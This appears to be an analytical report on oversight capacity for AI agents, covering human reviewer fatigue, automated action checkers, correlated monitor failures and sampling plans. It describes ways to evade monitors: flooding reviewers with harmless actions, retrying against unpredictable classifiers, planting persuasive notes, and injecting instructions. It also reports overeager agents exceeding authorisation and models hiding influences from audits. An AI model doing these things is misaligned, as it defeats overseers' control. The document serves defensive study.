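Reviewers can also be busy and confident and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a hidden defect that passed the available tests. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling sure of their work, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed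 the fault. A company therefore can't learn much about how well its reviewers catch problems by asking how confident they are or counting their clicks.

In an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure did not change how often people showed automation bias (deferring too readily to a machine), but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

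If reviewers tire, every unnecessary check makes the later ones worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which Emre Turan published in June 2026, works out what this would mean for an agent whose riskier actions go to a person. A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run on their own, and the guard escalates the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

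**reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (checks so far − capacity)**

Reliability stays at 100% until the reviewer has done more checks than their capacity, then falls to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything up to the 25th check, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, labelling 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Many were deliberately hard cases, such as a disguised command to delete files. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through at the best escalation rate and when the guard escalated everything.

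| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 checks | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 checks | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 checks | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalates it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating everything removes the guard's mistakes but gives the reviewer many harmless actions to check. Once the reviewer is past capacity, checking 20 harmless actions before a dangerous one can cut the chance of catching the dangerous one by 40 percentage points.

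An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, hiding the malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. When the guard escalated only 26%, the attack didn't work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, so the model can't show that real reviewers behave like this. The formula also leaves out rest breaks. Results from Anthropic's testers support the downward slope but not the starting point. Early in a session, the testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands, slightly less than the completely exhausted reviewer in Turan's model. The general warning about needless checks is plausible, but this table doesn't justify setting an escalation rate of 64%.

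The paper also suggests that reviewers may disagree about what counts as a mistake. Three simulated reviewers, each a persona played by a language model, labelled the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't measure how much human reviewers would disagree, but it suggests that a company should decide what its reviewers ought to stop before it measures how often they fail.

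### What patent examiners do with less time

The studies of agents mostly don't isolate the effect of time. The best evidence on that effect comes from patent offices, where the same person does the same job with fewer hours. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used data on more than a million applications decided by the US Patent Office between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on each application. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the allotted time by roughly 10% to 15%, and supervisors assign applications more or less at random, so the researchers could compare an examiner's decisions before and after a promotion.

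Patent examiners at the highest grade in the study get about half as much time per application as those at the lowest. Over that range, the share of applications an examiner grants rises by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also contribute a smaller share of the citations to earlier inventions, which suggests they search less. They make relatively fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most time because they often require piecing together several earlier documents.

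The extra patents seem to be weaker. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Inventions approved by US examiners at the top grade were 7 percentage points less likely to be patented in both places than those approved by examiners at the lowest grade.

Promoted examiners probably don't grant patents at a higher rate just because they are more experienced or lazier. The grant rate jumps at a promotion and then tends to drift down over the following years in the same grade, as if examiners were learning to work within the new time limit. Looser supervision at the senior grades could explain some of the rise there, but grant rates also rise at earlier promotions.

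Whether rushed reviewers approve too much or refuse too much depends on the rules. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse has to grant it. Most permission prompts for agents work similarly in practice, because approving takes one click and lets the work continue, while refusing requires a reason and often means dealing with what the agent does next. A reviewer who had to justify each approval in writing might refuse too much instead.

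In the patent data, grant rates rise step by step as examiners' hours shrink, whereas Romanchuk and Bondar claim that review collapses suddenly. But examiners still have hours for each application, so review could break down more suddenly at a much faster pace.

### How short a check can be

Review quality seems to decline gradually as time per action shrinks, so there is no natural minimum time for a check. A company can set one by deciding what share of harmful actions its reviewers must catch and finding the shortest average time in which they can do so. This time is the floor on T. Below it, reviewers still review actions, but they catch a smaller share of the harmful ones than the company requires.

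In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background each approved or denied 18 everyday actions by a simulated assistant. They took 142 seconds on average for all 18, or about 8 seconds an action. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people approved 40% of these. They blocked the other 60%, which is much better than Anthropic's testers did, but their task was easier in some ways. Each prompt described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the request, so people had no time to get used to every action being acceptable.

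Some actions take longer to judge because whether they are harmful depends on what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoices. In the study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using one of four displays. The last column below shows how many reviewers 1,000 actions an hour would keep busy if T were the median decision time.

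| What the reviewer sees | Median time | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Reviewers kept busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% | 4.5 |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% | 6.5 |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% | 10.7 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% | 9.2 |

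Ten reviewers could just about keep up using the display in the last row, but they would approve roughly a quarter of the unsafe actions. Even that is probably optimistic, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, each person made only 12 decisions, and average times are often longer than medians. The study varied what people saw, not how long they had, so it doesn't show that giving someone 33 seconds with a short description would help. For some prompts, the extra time wouldn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, so the reviewer has to open the script to judge the request.

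Better displays may reduce the minimum time a check takes. The last two rows contain identical facts, but people decided about 5 seconds faster when these were organised around the consequence. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, although that difference could be due to chance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of displaying an agent's work on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

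The minimum time a reviewer needs for each check can also rise over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who hand work to automated systems gradually lose the skills and situational knowledge they need to supervise it. If they're right, a reviewer who hasn't done the task manually for a year may need 3 minutes for a check that used to take 2.

Reviewers can therefore check every action only if T is at or above its floor and N × T ≤ c, the limit from the previous section. If the floor in the running example is 2 minutes, the ten reviewers can do 300 real checks an hour, however many approvals they record. If they divide their time evenly among all 1,000 actions, they may not complete a single check that meets the company's standard.

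## Making each check faster with automated checkers

Checking an action takes a person at least 2 minutes. A program can do some checks in a few thousandths of a second, but only when the question is narrow, such as whether a command is valid. Judging whether the user would have wanted the command takes a program longer and is much harder to get right.

### What each kind of checker can judge

The fastest checkers apply fixed rules to an action's type and its arguments, which are the details of the request, such as the amount of a payment. Besanson estimates that such a rule takes between microseconds and a few milliseconds, or tens of milliseconds if the program has to look something up. For example, the rule that holds every purchase order of €50,000 or more will always stop a €60,000 order, but it can't check whether a €40,000 order makes sense.

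In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a rule-based checker for shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to control a computer. The checker tests whether a command is grammatical, whether the tool it names exists on the machine, and whether that tool accepts the options given. A typical check took 2.55 milliseconds, so checking the running example's 1,000 actions an hour would take one computer under 3 seconds.

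The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from the test of options, because the program hadn't extracted every option from the tools' help pages. The tests of grammar and existence produced no false alarms and caught half of the invalid commands, mostly because half the errors in Althoubi's test set were of those two kinds. None of these tests checks whether a command does what the user intended, so a correctly typed command that deletes the customer database passes all of them.

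Fixed rules can also cover a sequence of actions, which helps catch harm that builds up from individually harmless steps. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what an agent has done and checks each new action against rules about order and data. In the paper's main example, an agent processing dashcam video for a self-driving car estimates how the camera moved. A rule requires the agent to validate that estimate before using it, but the agent skips the validation. Every action looks normal by itself and the final file passes its format check, yet the car's planning software could end up treating a pedestrian as background. VIGIL finds no validation in the record and blocks the step that uses the estimate.

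In VIGIL, a language model translates rules from ordinary documentation into a formal language. A solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) then checks whether the agent has broken any of them. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per trace (the record of one run). Translation took 4.05 seconds of this, and the solver's online check took 0.27. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules so that the agent waits only for the online check. In the running example, 0.27 seconds per action is a checking load of 0.075, or 7.5% of one checker's time. Spending the full 4.38 seconds on every action would raise the load to 1.2.

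VIGIL caught 69 of 72 runs that broke a rule and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 that didn't. When the researchers gave the whole record to the same language model and asked it to judge directly, it caught 48 and wrongly flagged 5. The test set favours VIGIL, because Li and colleagues built it around the kind of violation the system targets. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark where most violations are visible in a single action, the two methods performed almost identically.

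Some harmful actions don't break any written rule. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable actions, can detect patterns that nobody has described, and it produces a result without writing out its reasoning. It will be less reliable on actions unlike the examples it was trained on.

Language models that reason before they answer are the slowest automated checkers, but they can judge the most, including whether an action matches what the user asked for when the request was vague. Besanson estimates that a call to a strong model takes tens of seconds. Extra time seems to improve accuracy. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak model catches more of a stronger agent's misbehaviour when it has more computing time to think. A company that uses reasoning models therefore has to choose between speed and accuracy, as it does with human reviewers,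 but it can add more models in seconds.

### A fast filter followed by a slower check

A company can save time by having its automated checker reason only about actions that look suspicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's classifier does this for actions that the company's lists of safe tools and edits don't already allow.

A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, then answers with a single token, about the length of a short word. Its instructions are to block an action if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model reads it all again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.

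Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 of its employees' real tool calls. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions stopped | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
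| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the more careful reasoning stage makes the system miss more harmful actions, because that stage receives only the actions that the filter has flagged. It can release those actions but can't catch any that the filter let through. It released about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged and about 11% of the harmful ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the checking model treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the checking model's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

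The 17% figure is very uncertain because it corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That range assumes the 52 cases are a random sample of overeager actions, but an employee refused or someone later flagged each of them, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side would take about 220 cases, which are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session first.

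### The average time per check

Let t1 be the time the filter takes, t2 the time the reasoning takes, and p the share of actions that the filter flags. Every action takes t1, and a share p of them takes another t2, so the average time per check is

**T = t1 + p × t2**

Anthropic doesn't report its times, so this example assumes that the filter takes half a second, the reasoning takes 10 seconds, and 10 of the company's 1,000 actions an hour are harmful. At Anthropic's error rates, the filter flags about 84 harmless actions and 9 harmful ones, so p is about 9.3%. The average check then takes 0.5 + 0.093 × 10, or about 1.4 seconds. Checking every action with reasoning would take 10 seconds per action, seven times as long.

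A blocking check of 1.4 seconds barely slows the agents down. Each agent could still take 19.8 actions an hour, compared with at most 12 when a person checks every action. An agent that works ten times as fast could take 185 of a possible 200 actions an hour, but only 26 if it had to wait for a person to check each one.

The filter saves this much time only if it flags a small share of actions. If it flagged half of them, the average delay would rise to 5.5 seconds. Individual delays also differ widely from the average, since most actions wait half a second and flagged ones wait 10.5 seconds.

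### How much still reaches people

If the automated checker escalates some actions, the limit N × T ≤ c applies again to those actions, this time with human reviewers:

**escalated share × N × human T ≤ c**

Ten reviewers who need 2 minutes per check can review at most 30% of the company's 1,000 actions an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier blocks about 4 harmless actions an hour. Reviewing these takes 8 minutes, or about 0.13 of one reviewer's time. If 10 actions an hour are harmful, the classifier also blocks about 8 of those, which brings the total review time to about 24 minutes, or 0.4 of one reviewer's time.

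The drawback is that some harmful actions never reach a person. At a miss rate of 17%, about 1.7 such actions run every hour, or between 0.9 and 3 if the true rate lies within the confidence interval. The table compares this arrangement with two others.

| Arrangement | Actions people check per hour | Reviewers kept busy | Harmful actions that never reach a person, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check everything | 1,000 | 33.3 | 0 |
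| Fast filter, then people | 93 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Filter and reasoning, then people | 12 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The company already has ten reviewers, so it could skip the reasoning stage and have them check everything the filter flags. They would have more than 6 minutes for each action, and about one in ten would be harmful, so they would have good reason to pay attention. But the reasoning stage stops about 89% of the harmful actions it receives, and the reviewers would have to do better than that for the change to improve safety. That would be hard, since reviewers with the best display in the study of 80 volunteers still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

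When an action is blocked in Claude Code, the software returns the refusal to the agent with a reason instead of automatically sending the action to a person. The agent usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission, so a false alarm usually delays the work by only one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

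### Whether a check should call another model

Besanson calls any runtime check that needs another language-model call "structurally suspect" because the extra call roughly doubles the time each step takes and makes the check as unpredictable as the agent it is supposed to restrain. Althoubi also prefers fixed checks, because a second model can make mistakes too.

The objection that checking takes too long is right if the model reasons at length about every action. It is much weaker against a system that gives a one-word answer for most actions and reasons about fewer than one in ten.

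The objection about unpredictability is stronger. A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same action every time, so an agent gains nothing by trying again, but a model may change its verdict. If each attempt at a harmful action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because repeated verdicts on the same action probably agree far more often than independent ones would. The risk is still a good reason to limit how many refusals an agent can receive before a person steps in.

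But a model can stop actions that no sensible rule would forbid. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. A fixed rule banning the administrator role would also stop people who need it. In the experiment where human testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the classifier stopped 89%.

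Besanson's position makes the most sense for limits that a company can state exactly. If no agent may pay more than €50,000 without a manager's approval, ordinary code can compare the payment with the limit, so there's no reason to accept a language model's 17% miss rate. The VIGIL results also support this position, since the same model did much better when it wrote rules for a solver than when it judged the runs itself. But whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user meant, and no one can write a precise rule for that beforehand. In those cases, the realistic alternative to a model is a person, who is slower and may well miss more.

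### When the checker and the agent share blind spots

Catalini and colleagues warn that if a checker shares the agent's blind spots, the measured share of verified work can look stable while the quality of the work declines. Their argument is theoretical, but other researchers have measured how often AI systems make the same mistakes.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) compared two automated agents on 82,332 cases of triage, the sorting of cases by seriousness. Each agent was wrong about 19% to 20% of the time. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. When one agent was wrong, the other was also wrong about 69% of the time. Sending people only the cases where the agents disagreed would have missed more than 90% of the cases that the agents dangerously underrated, because the agents agreed on them.

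Suppose the company adds a second checker that also misses 17% of harmful actions. If the two checkers' errors were independent, only 2.9% of harmful actions would get past both. If the second checker missed 69% of what the first missed, nearly 12% would get past both. This overlap will differ from task to task, so a company has to measure it before claiming the lower number.

A more capable checker would still share some of the agent's errors. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a system can't discover, from its own perceptions, a difference it can't perceive. If an agent is about to delete a live database, and nothing in its information distinguishes that database from a test copy, a checker with the same information can't tell them apart either, however long it reasons. The checker needs more evidence, such as a list of which databases are live.

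In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that what a checker reads can matter more than which model it runs on. In the experiment, twelve small models from four families decided whether to approve payments. Each model checked the payment against one of three sources, such as the invoice or the company's own record of the supplier. Forged evidence fooled only the models that read it. Three models reading the same forged invoice therefore offer little more protection than one, even if different companies made them.

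Zanolini proposes approving a payment only if the models that approve it have read at least two different sources between them. This rule was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, but it blocked only 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%.

It didn't survive every attack. The agent could attach a note to each payment, and an attacker could use the note to claim, for example, that the supplier was under investigation. Such notes led small models from every family to refuse correct payments. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored them, as did Gemini 4 Argon with one exception. One note left approvals from only a single source, so no rule based on the twelve models alone could be both safe and reliable against every attack. Adding a simple program that compares the payment's details with the records fixed this for the attacks that Zanolini tested, because persuasive text has no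 effect on such a program. A fast rule can therefore be worth running alongside a much more capable model. But the method needs independent records, and for some questions, such as whether the user wanted a file deleted, the user's messages may be the only evidence.

Anthropic takes a related precaution by removing the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier's input, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. The classifier then can't tell whether a job number came from a real search or the agent made it up, but including the extra text made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Leaving out the agent's reasoning may also lose less information over time, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

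### Checking the checker

Naito's objection that AI verification must itself be verified is easiest to answer for fixed rules, because a person can read a rule once and it then applies to every action. VIGIL raised one false alarm when an agent moved a single calendar event. The documentation restricted bulk calendar changes, but the language model left out the word "bulk" when it translated the rule. A person comparing the two versions could have spotted the omission. The reading work grows with the number of rules, and doubling the number of agents doesn't double it.

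Besanson has also written a program that audits the log afterwards. For each action, it confirms that every applicable rule ran at the right point and that the system responded as the rule required. The audit needs no language model, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of actions times the number of rules. It can prove that the checks took place, but not that the rules were any good.

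It is much harder to predict how a model-based checker will behave by reading its instructions, so its developers have to test it on cases where they already know the answer. AISI did this with a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations of AI models. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified to estimate how many it missed. The monitor could still miss some cheating, so AISI treats its counts as a lower bound.

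Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test its classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The classifier caught about half of the attacks in this second set that it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result is convincing because the second set was hidden from Anthropic. A developer who knows every test case could fix those cases without improving the classifier more generally.

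A perfect test score can also be weak evidence that a checker works. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in material they would read, and none of its 720 attempts worked on Claude models protected by the classifier. But only 0.09% of attempts worked on recent Claude models without it. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average even without the classifier.

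## Checking a sample of actions

At 2 minutes per action, the ten reviewers can check only 300 of the 1,000 actions each hour. If they choose the 300 properly, the company can also learn a good deal about the 700 they don't check.

The share of actions that the company selects for a check is the **sampling rate**, f. Sampling reduces the checking load from N × T to f × N × T, and the team keeps up only if this is at most c. Dividing both sides by N × T gives the highest rate the company can afford:

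**f ≤ c ÷ (N × T)**

In the running example that is 10 ÷ 33.3, or 30%. The company might choose 27%, because waits get long near the limit. If the agents became ten times as fast, the limit would drop to 3%.

### The chance of catching a harmful action

Reviewers catch a harmful action only if it lands in the sample and they recognise it as harmful. If q is the chance that a check recognises a harmful action, they catch any given one with probability f × q. With f at 0.3 and q at 0.9, that is 27%. The chance that k harmful actions all escape is (1 − f × q)^k, so

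**chance of catching at least one of k = 1 − (1 − f × q)^k**

On average, it takes 1 ÷ (f × q) harmful actions to get the first catch, which here is 3.7. A q of 0.9 may be optimistic, since the testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The table shows results for both values of q, with 30% of actions sampled.

| Harmful actions so far | At least one caught, q = 90% | At least one caught, q = 13.6% |
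|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 4% |
| 3 | 61% | 12% |
| 5 | 79% | 19% |
| 10 | 96% | 34% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 57% |

With the testers' detection rate, the first catch would come on average at the 24th or 25th harmful action.

The formula treats misses as independent, so missing one harmful action doesn't change the chance of catching the next similar one. In practice, reviewers often miss the same kinds of harm repeatedly. Suppose they always recognise nine kinds of harm in ten and never recognise the tenth. The average q is still 0.9, but the chance of catching at least one of ten harmful actions of the same kind falls from 96% to 87%, and it can't exceed 90% however many actions they sample.

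Only the product of f and q matters, so hurried checking of every action can catch more harm than careful sampling. Reviewers who spend 36 seconds on each of the 1,000 actions catch more than those who carefully check a 30% sample if their q at that speed is above 27%. The volunteers who used the best display in the study of 80 people did much better than that in about half a minute per action, but Anthropic's testers did worse. A company could find out which method works better for its own reviewers by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions and measuring q at both speeds.

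### What a sample is good for

Sampling is a poor way to stop one particular action. If an agent tries once to delete the customer database, checking a 30% sample of actions will let the deletion through 73% of the time, even if each sampled action is held until its check is finished.

Sampling is much better at finding a fault that keeps recurring. Suppose the agents have misread an instruction, making 1% of their actions harmful. The reviewers see about three harmful actions an hour and recognise 2.7 of them, so the first catch takes about 22 minutes on average. If the company had ten times as many agents with the same fault and no more reviewers, the share of actions reviewed, f, would fall to 3%. The first catch would still take 22 minutes, because 1% of the actions reviewed would still be harmful. But the agents would take 37 harmful actions in that time instead of 3.7.

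Rarer failures take many more checks to find. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes auditing how well people understand research that AI has helped to produce, calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of cases fail. By the same arithmetic, the same chance would require 459 checks if 1% of cases fail and about 4,600 if 1 in 1,000 fail. The ten reviewers would need an hour and a half for 459 checks and more than 15 hours for 4,600, even if they never missed a failure.

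Sampling also lets a company estimate how often its agents do harm. In an eight-hour day the reviewers make 2,400 checks. If 1% of all actions are harmful and q is 0.9, they find about 22 harmful actions. After correcting for the misses, the company could estimate with 95% confidence that the true rate is between roughly 0.6% and 1.4%. The precision depends almost entirely on how many harmful actions turn up in the sample, so a company with 500 agents would learn as much from 2,400 checks as one with 50. But if the rate were 0.1%, a day's checks would find only about two harmful actions, and the company would need ten days of checks to reach the same relative precision.

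### What a clean sample proves

Reviewers will often find no harmful actions. The company can then use the **rule of three** to put an upper limit on the true rate. If n random checks are all clean, the rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because, if a share r of actions is harmful, the chance of that result is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So 3,000 clean checks, which take the ten reviewers ten hours, put the limit at about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the company's agents could still be taking one harmful action every hour.

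The rule comes from medicine, where researchers use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, warns that zero observed events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and that it matters how thoroughly the researchers looked. For agents, q measures that thoroughness, and the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × q). With a q of 0.9, 3,000 clean checks bound the rate at 1 in 900, close to the 1 in 1,000 that perfect checks would give. With a q of 0.136, the level Anthropic's testers achieved, the same record only rules out rates above 1 in 136.

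The bound also gets much weaker for small groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers can apply the rule to subgroups of patients. If just 60 of the 3,000 checked actions were payments, the record rules out only harm rates above 5% for payments. A clean record also describes the agents as they were when reviewers checked them. Agents with a new model or tool may behave differently, so the count should start again.

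### Why rare errors are costly to measure

Some systems give a confidence score with each verdict, and a company might let an action run whenever its automated checker is at least 99% sure. That is safe only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that the checker is right 99% of the time when it is 99% sure. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proves a limit on how precisely anyone can measure the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If m is the number of test cases and ε is the model's error rate, the estimate will be off, in the worst case, by an amount proportional to

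**(L × ε ÷ m)^(1/3)**

L limits how sharply the gap can change with the confidence score. The proof does not settle a small logarithmic factor. Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times for an ordinary rate such as the share of harmful actions.

Wang also finds a threshold at m × ε ≈ 1. Below it, the test set probably contains no errors, and no method can detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate. The rule of three reflects the same difficulty. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, 300 checks will usually find no harmful actions, and the company then can't tell those agents from perfectly safe ones.

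Wang sums this up as "better models are harder to audit". This is true of relative precision, since it gets harder to tell whether an already small error is half or twice as large as the developer believes. In absolute terms, however, the formula implies that the same number of tests gives a smaller uncertainty for a better model.

The cube-root result assumes that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, that every test case has a correct answer to compare with, and that the auditor takes cases as they come. An auditor who can choose which confidence levels to test does better, with an uncertainty proportional to √(ε ÷ m). The limit concerns calibration, so it doesn't apply to a company that only counts harmful actions. Wang also argues that the amount of testing needed can double with each step an agent takes, reaching about 1,000 times as much for ten steps, but this assumes that errors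 compound as badly as possible.

A company that wants a second AI model to check its sample still needs someone to find out which answers were right. Wang points out that a calibrated model and an uncalibrated one can produce exactly the same answers and confidence scores, so a judge that sees only those can't tell the two apart. This is another reason to test automated checkers on cases with known answers.

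### Choosing which actions to check

Uniform sampling gives every action the same chance of being checked. The results are easy to interpret, but reviewers spend most of their time on harmless, routine actions. Risk-weighted sampling checks actions more often if a program scores them as dangerous.

Suppose 10 of the company's 1,000 actions an hour are harmful, q is 0.9, and a program picks out the 300 riskiest-looking actions. The reviewers could check all 300, or they could hedge by checking a random 200 of them and a random 100 of the other 700. The table shows how many harmful actions they would catch per hour, depending on how good the score is.

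| | Score works: 9 of 10 harmful actions among the riskiest 300 | Score is useless: 3 of 10 | Score is misleading: 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Riskiest 300 only | 8.1 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 200 risky, 100 others | 5.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

A useless score catches about as many harmful actions as uniform sampling, since it picks actions no better or worse than chance. A score that ranks harmful actions as safe is more dangerous. This may happen when its designers didn't think of that kind of harm. Reviewers who check only the riskiest 300 actions would find nothing, and their records would look just like those of a company with perfectly safe agents.

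The hedged plan catches about a third fewer harmful actions when the score works, but it can show reviewers that the score has failed and still lets them estimate the overall rate of harmful actions. An action outside the risky group has a one in seven chance of being checked, so each harmful one found there counts as about seven in the estimate. *Comprehension Audits* similarly recommends choosing some audits at random so that auditors can track trends, and relying more on signs of risk when failures are rare.

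Targeting can bring large gains. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, replayed 824 recorded trials of agents handling airline requests in 70 test scenarios. Their method first chose scenarios based on their features and how much a failure would matter, then updated its choices as failures came in. It cut the share of the testing budget used on scenarios that never fail from 34% to 2.8%. The advantage shrank as the budget approached the size of the whole collection, which makes sense because someone who can test nearly everything gains little by choosing. The scenarios stayed the same whatever the tester did, so the result is only weak evidence about agents that react to being checked.

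A risk score is especially unreliable if it depends on what the agent reports about itself. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that report how much each part of their input influenced an answer. An auditor can test a claim by changing that part and seeing whether the answer changes, but can run only a few such tests. If the auditor concentrates on the parts that the model reports as important, the model can avoid all scrutiny by reporting that nothing mattered, while even an honest report loses points because each test is noisy. Zhang and colleagues prove that choosing some tests without regard to the report makes honesty the better strategy of the two. When they spelled out the payoffs, real language models switched between honest reports and hiding influences almost exactly as the theory predicts, but the models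 responded much less when they had to work out the payoffs themselves. If the company's agents label their own actions as risky or routine, some checks should therefore ignore the labels.

### Returning to full inspection after a fault

A fixed sampling rate spends as much effort on agents that have just caused trouble as on agents with a long clean record. The statistician Harold Dodge published a plan in 1943 that adjusts the rate automatically. Dodge designed it for factory production lines, and Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes it in two steps:

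1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f, chosen without bias. As soon as an inspected item is defective, go back to step 1.

If a steady share h of items is defective, the average share that the plan inspects is

**f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × (1 − h)^i)**

Suppose the company sets f at 10% and i at 100. On average, the reviewers then check 11% of actions if 0.1% are harmful, 23% if 1% are harmful, and 95% if 5% are harmful. Because the reviewers check more after finding a harmful action, the share of all actions that are both harmful and unchecked never exceeds about 1.1% on average, whatever h is. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit.

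During step 1, the company's 50 agents must slow down to 300 actions an hour, the most that ten reviewers can check. If 1% of actions are harmful, step 1 takes an average of 173 actions, or about 35 minutes, and step 2 then lasts about an hour. Overall, the agents take around 740 actions an hour, far more than the 300 they could take if people always checked everything. The slowdown also comes when the agents have just given a reason for it.

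False alarms could make the plan unworkable. In the study of 80 volunteers, people using the best display refused 14% of harmless actions. At that rate, getting 100 approvals in a row would take an average of tens of millions of actions, so the agents would in effect never leave step 1. The company would need to confirm each refusal before letting it reset the count. Later versions of the plan are also less strict. One returns to full inspection only if a second defect turns up soon after the first, and others raise or lower the inspection rate in several stages.

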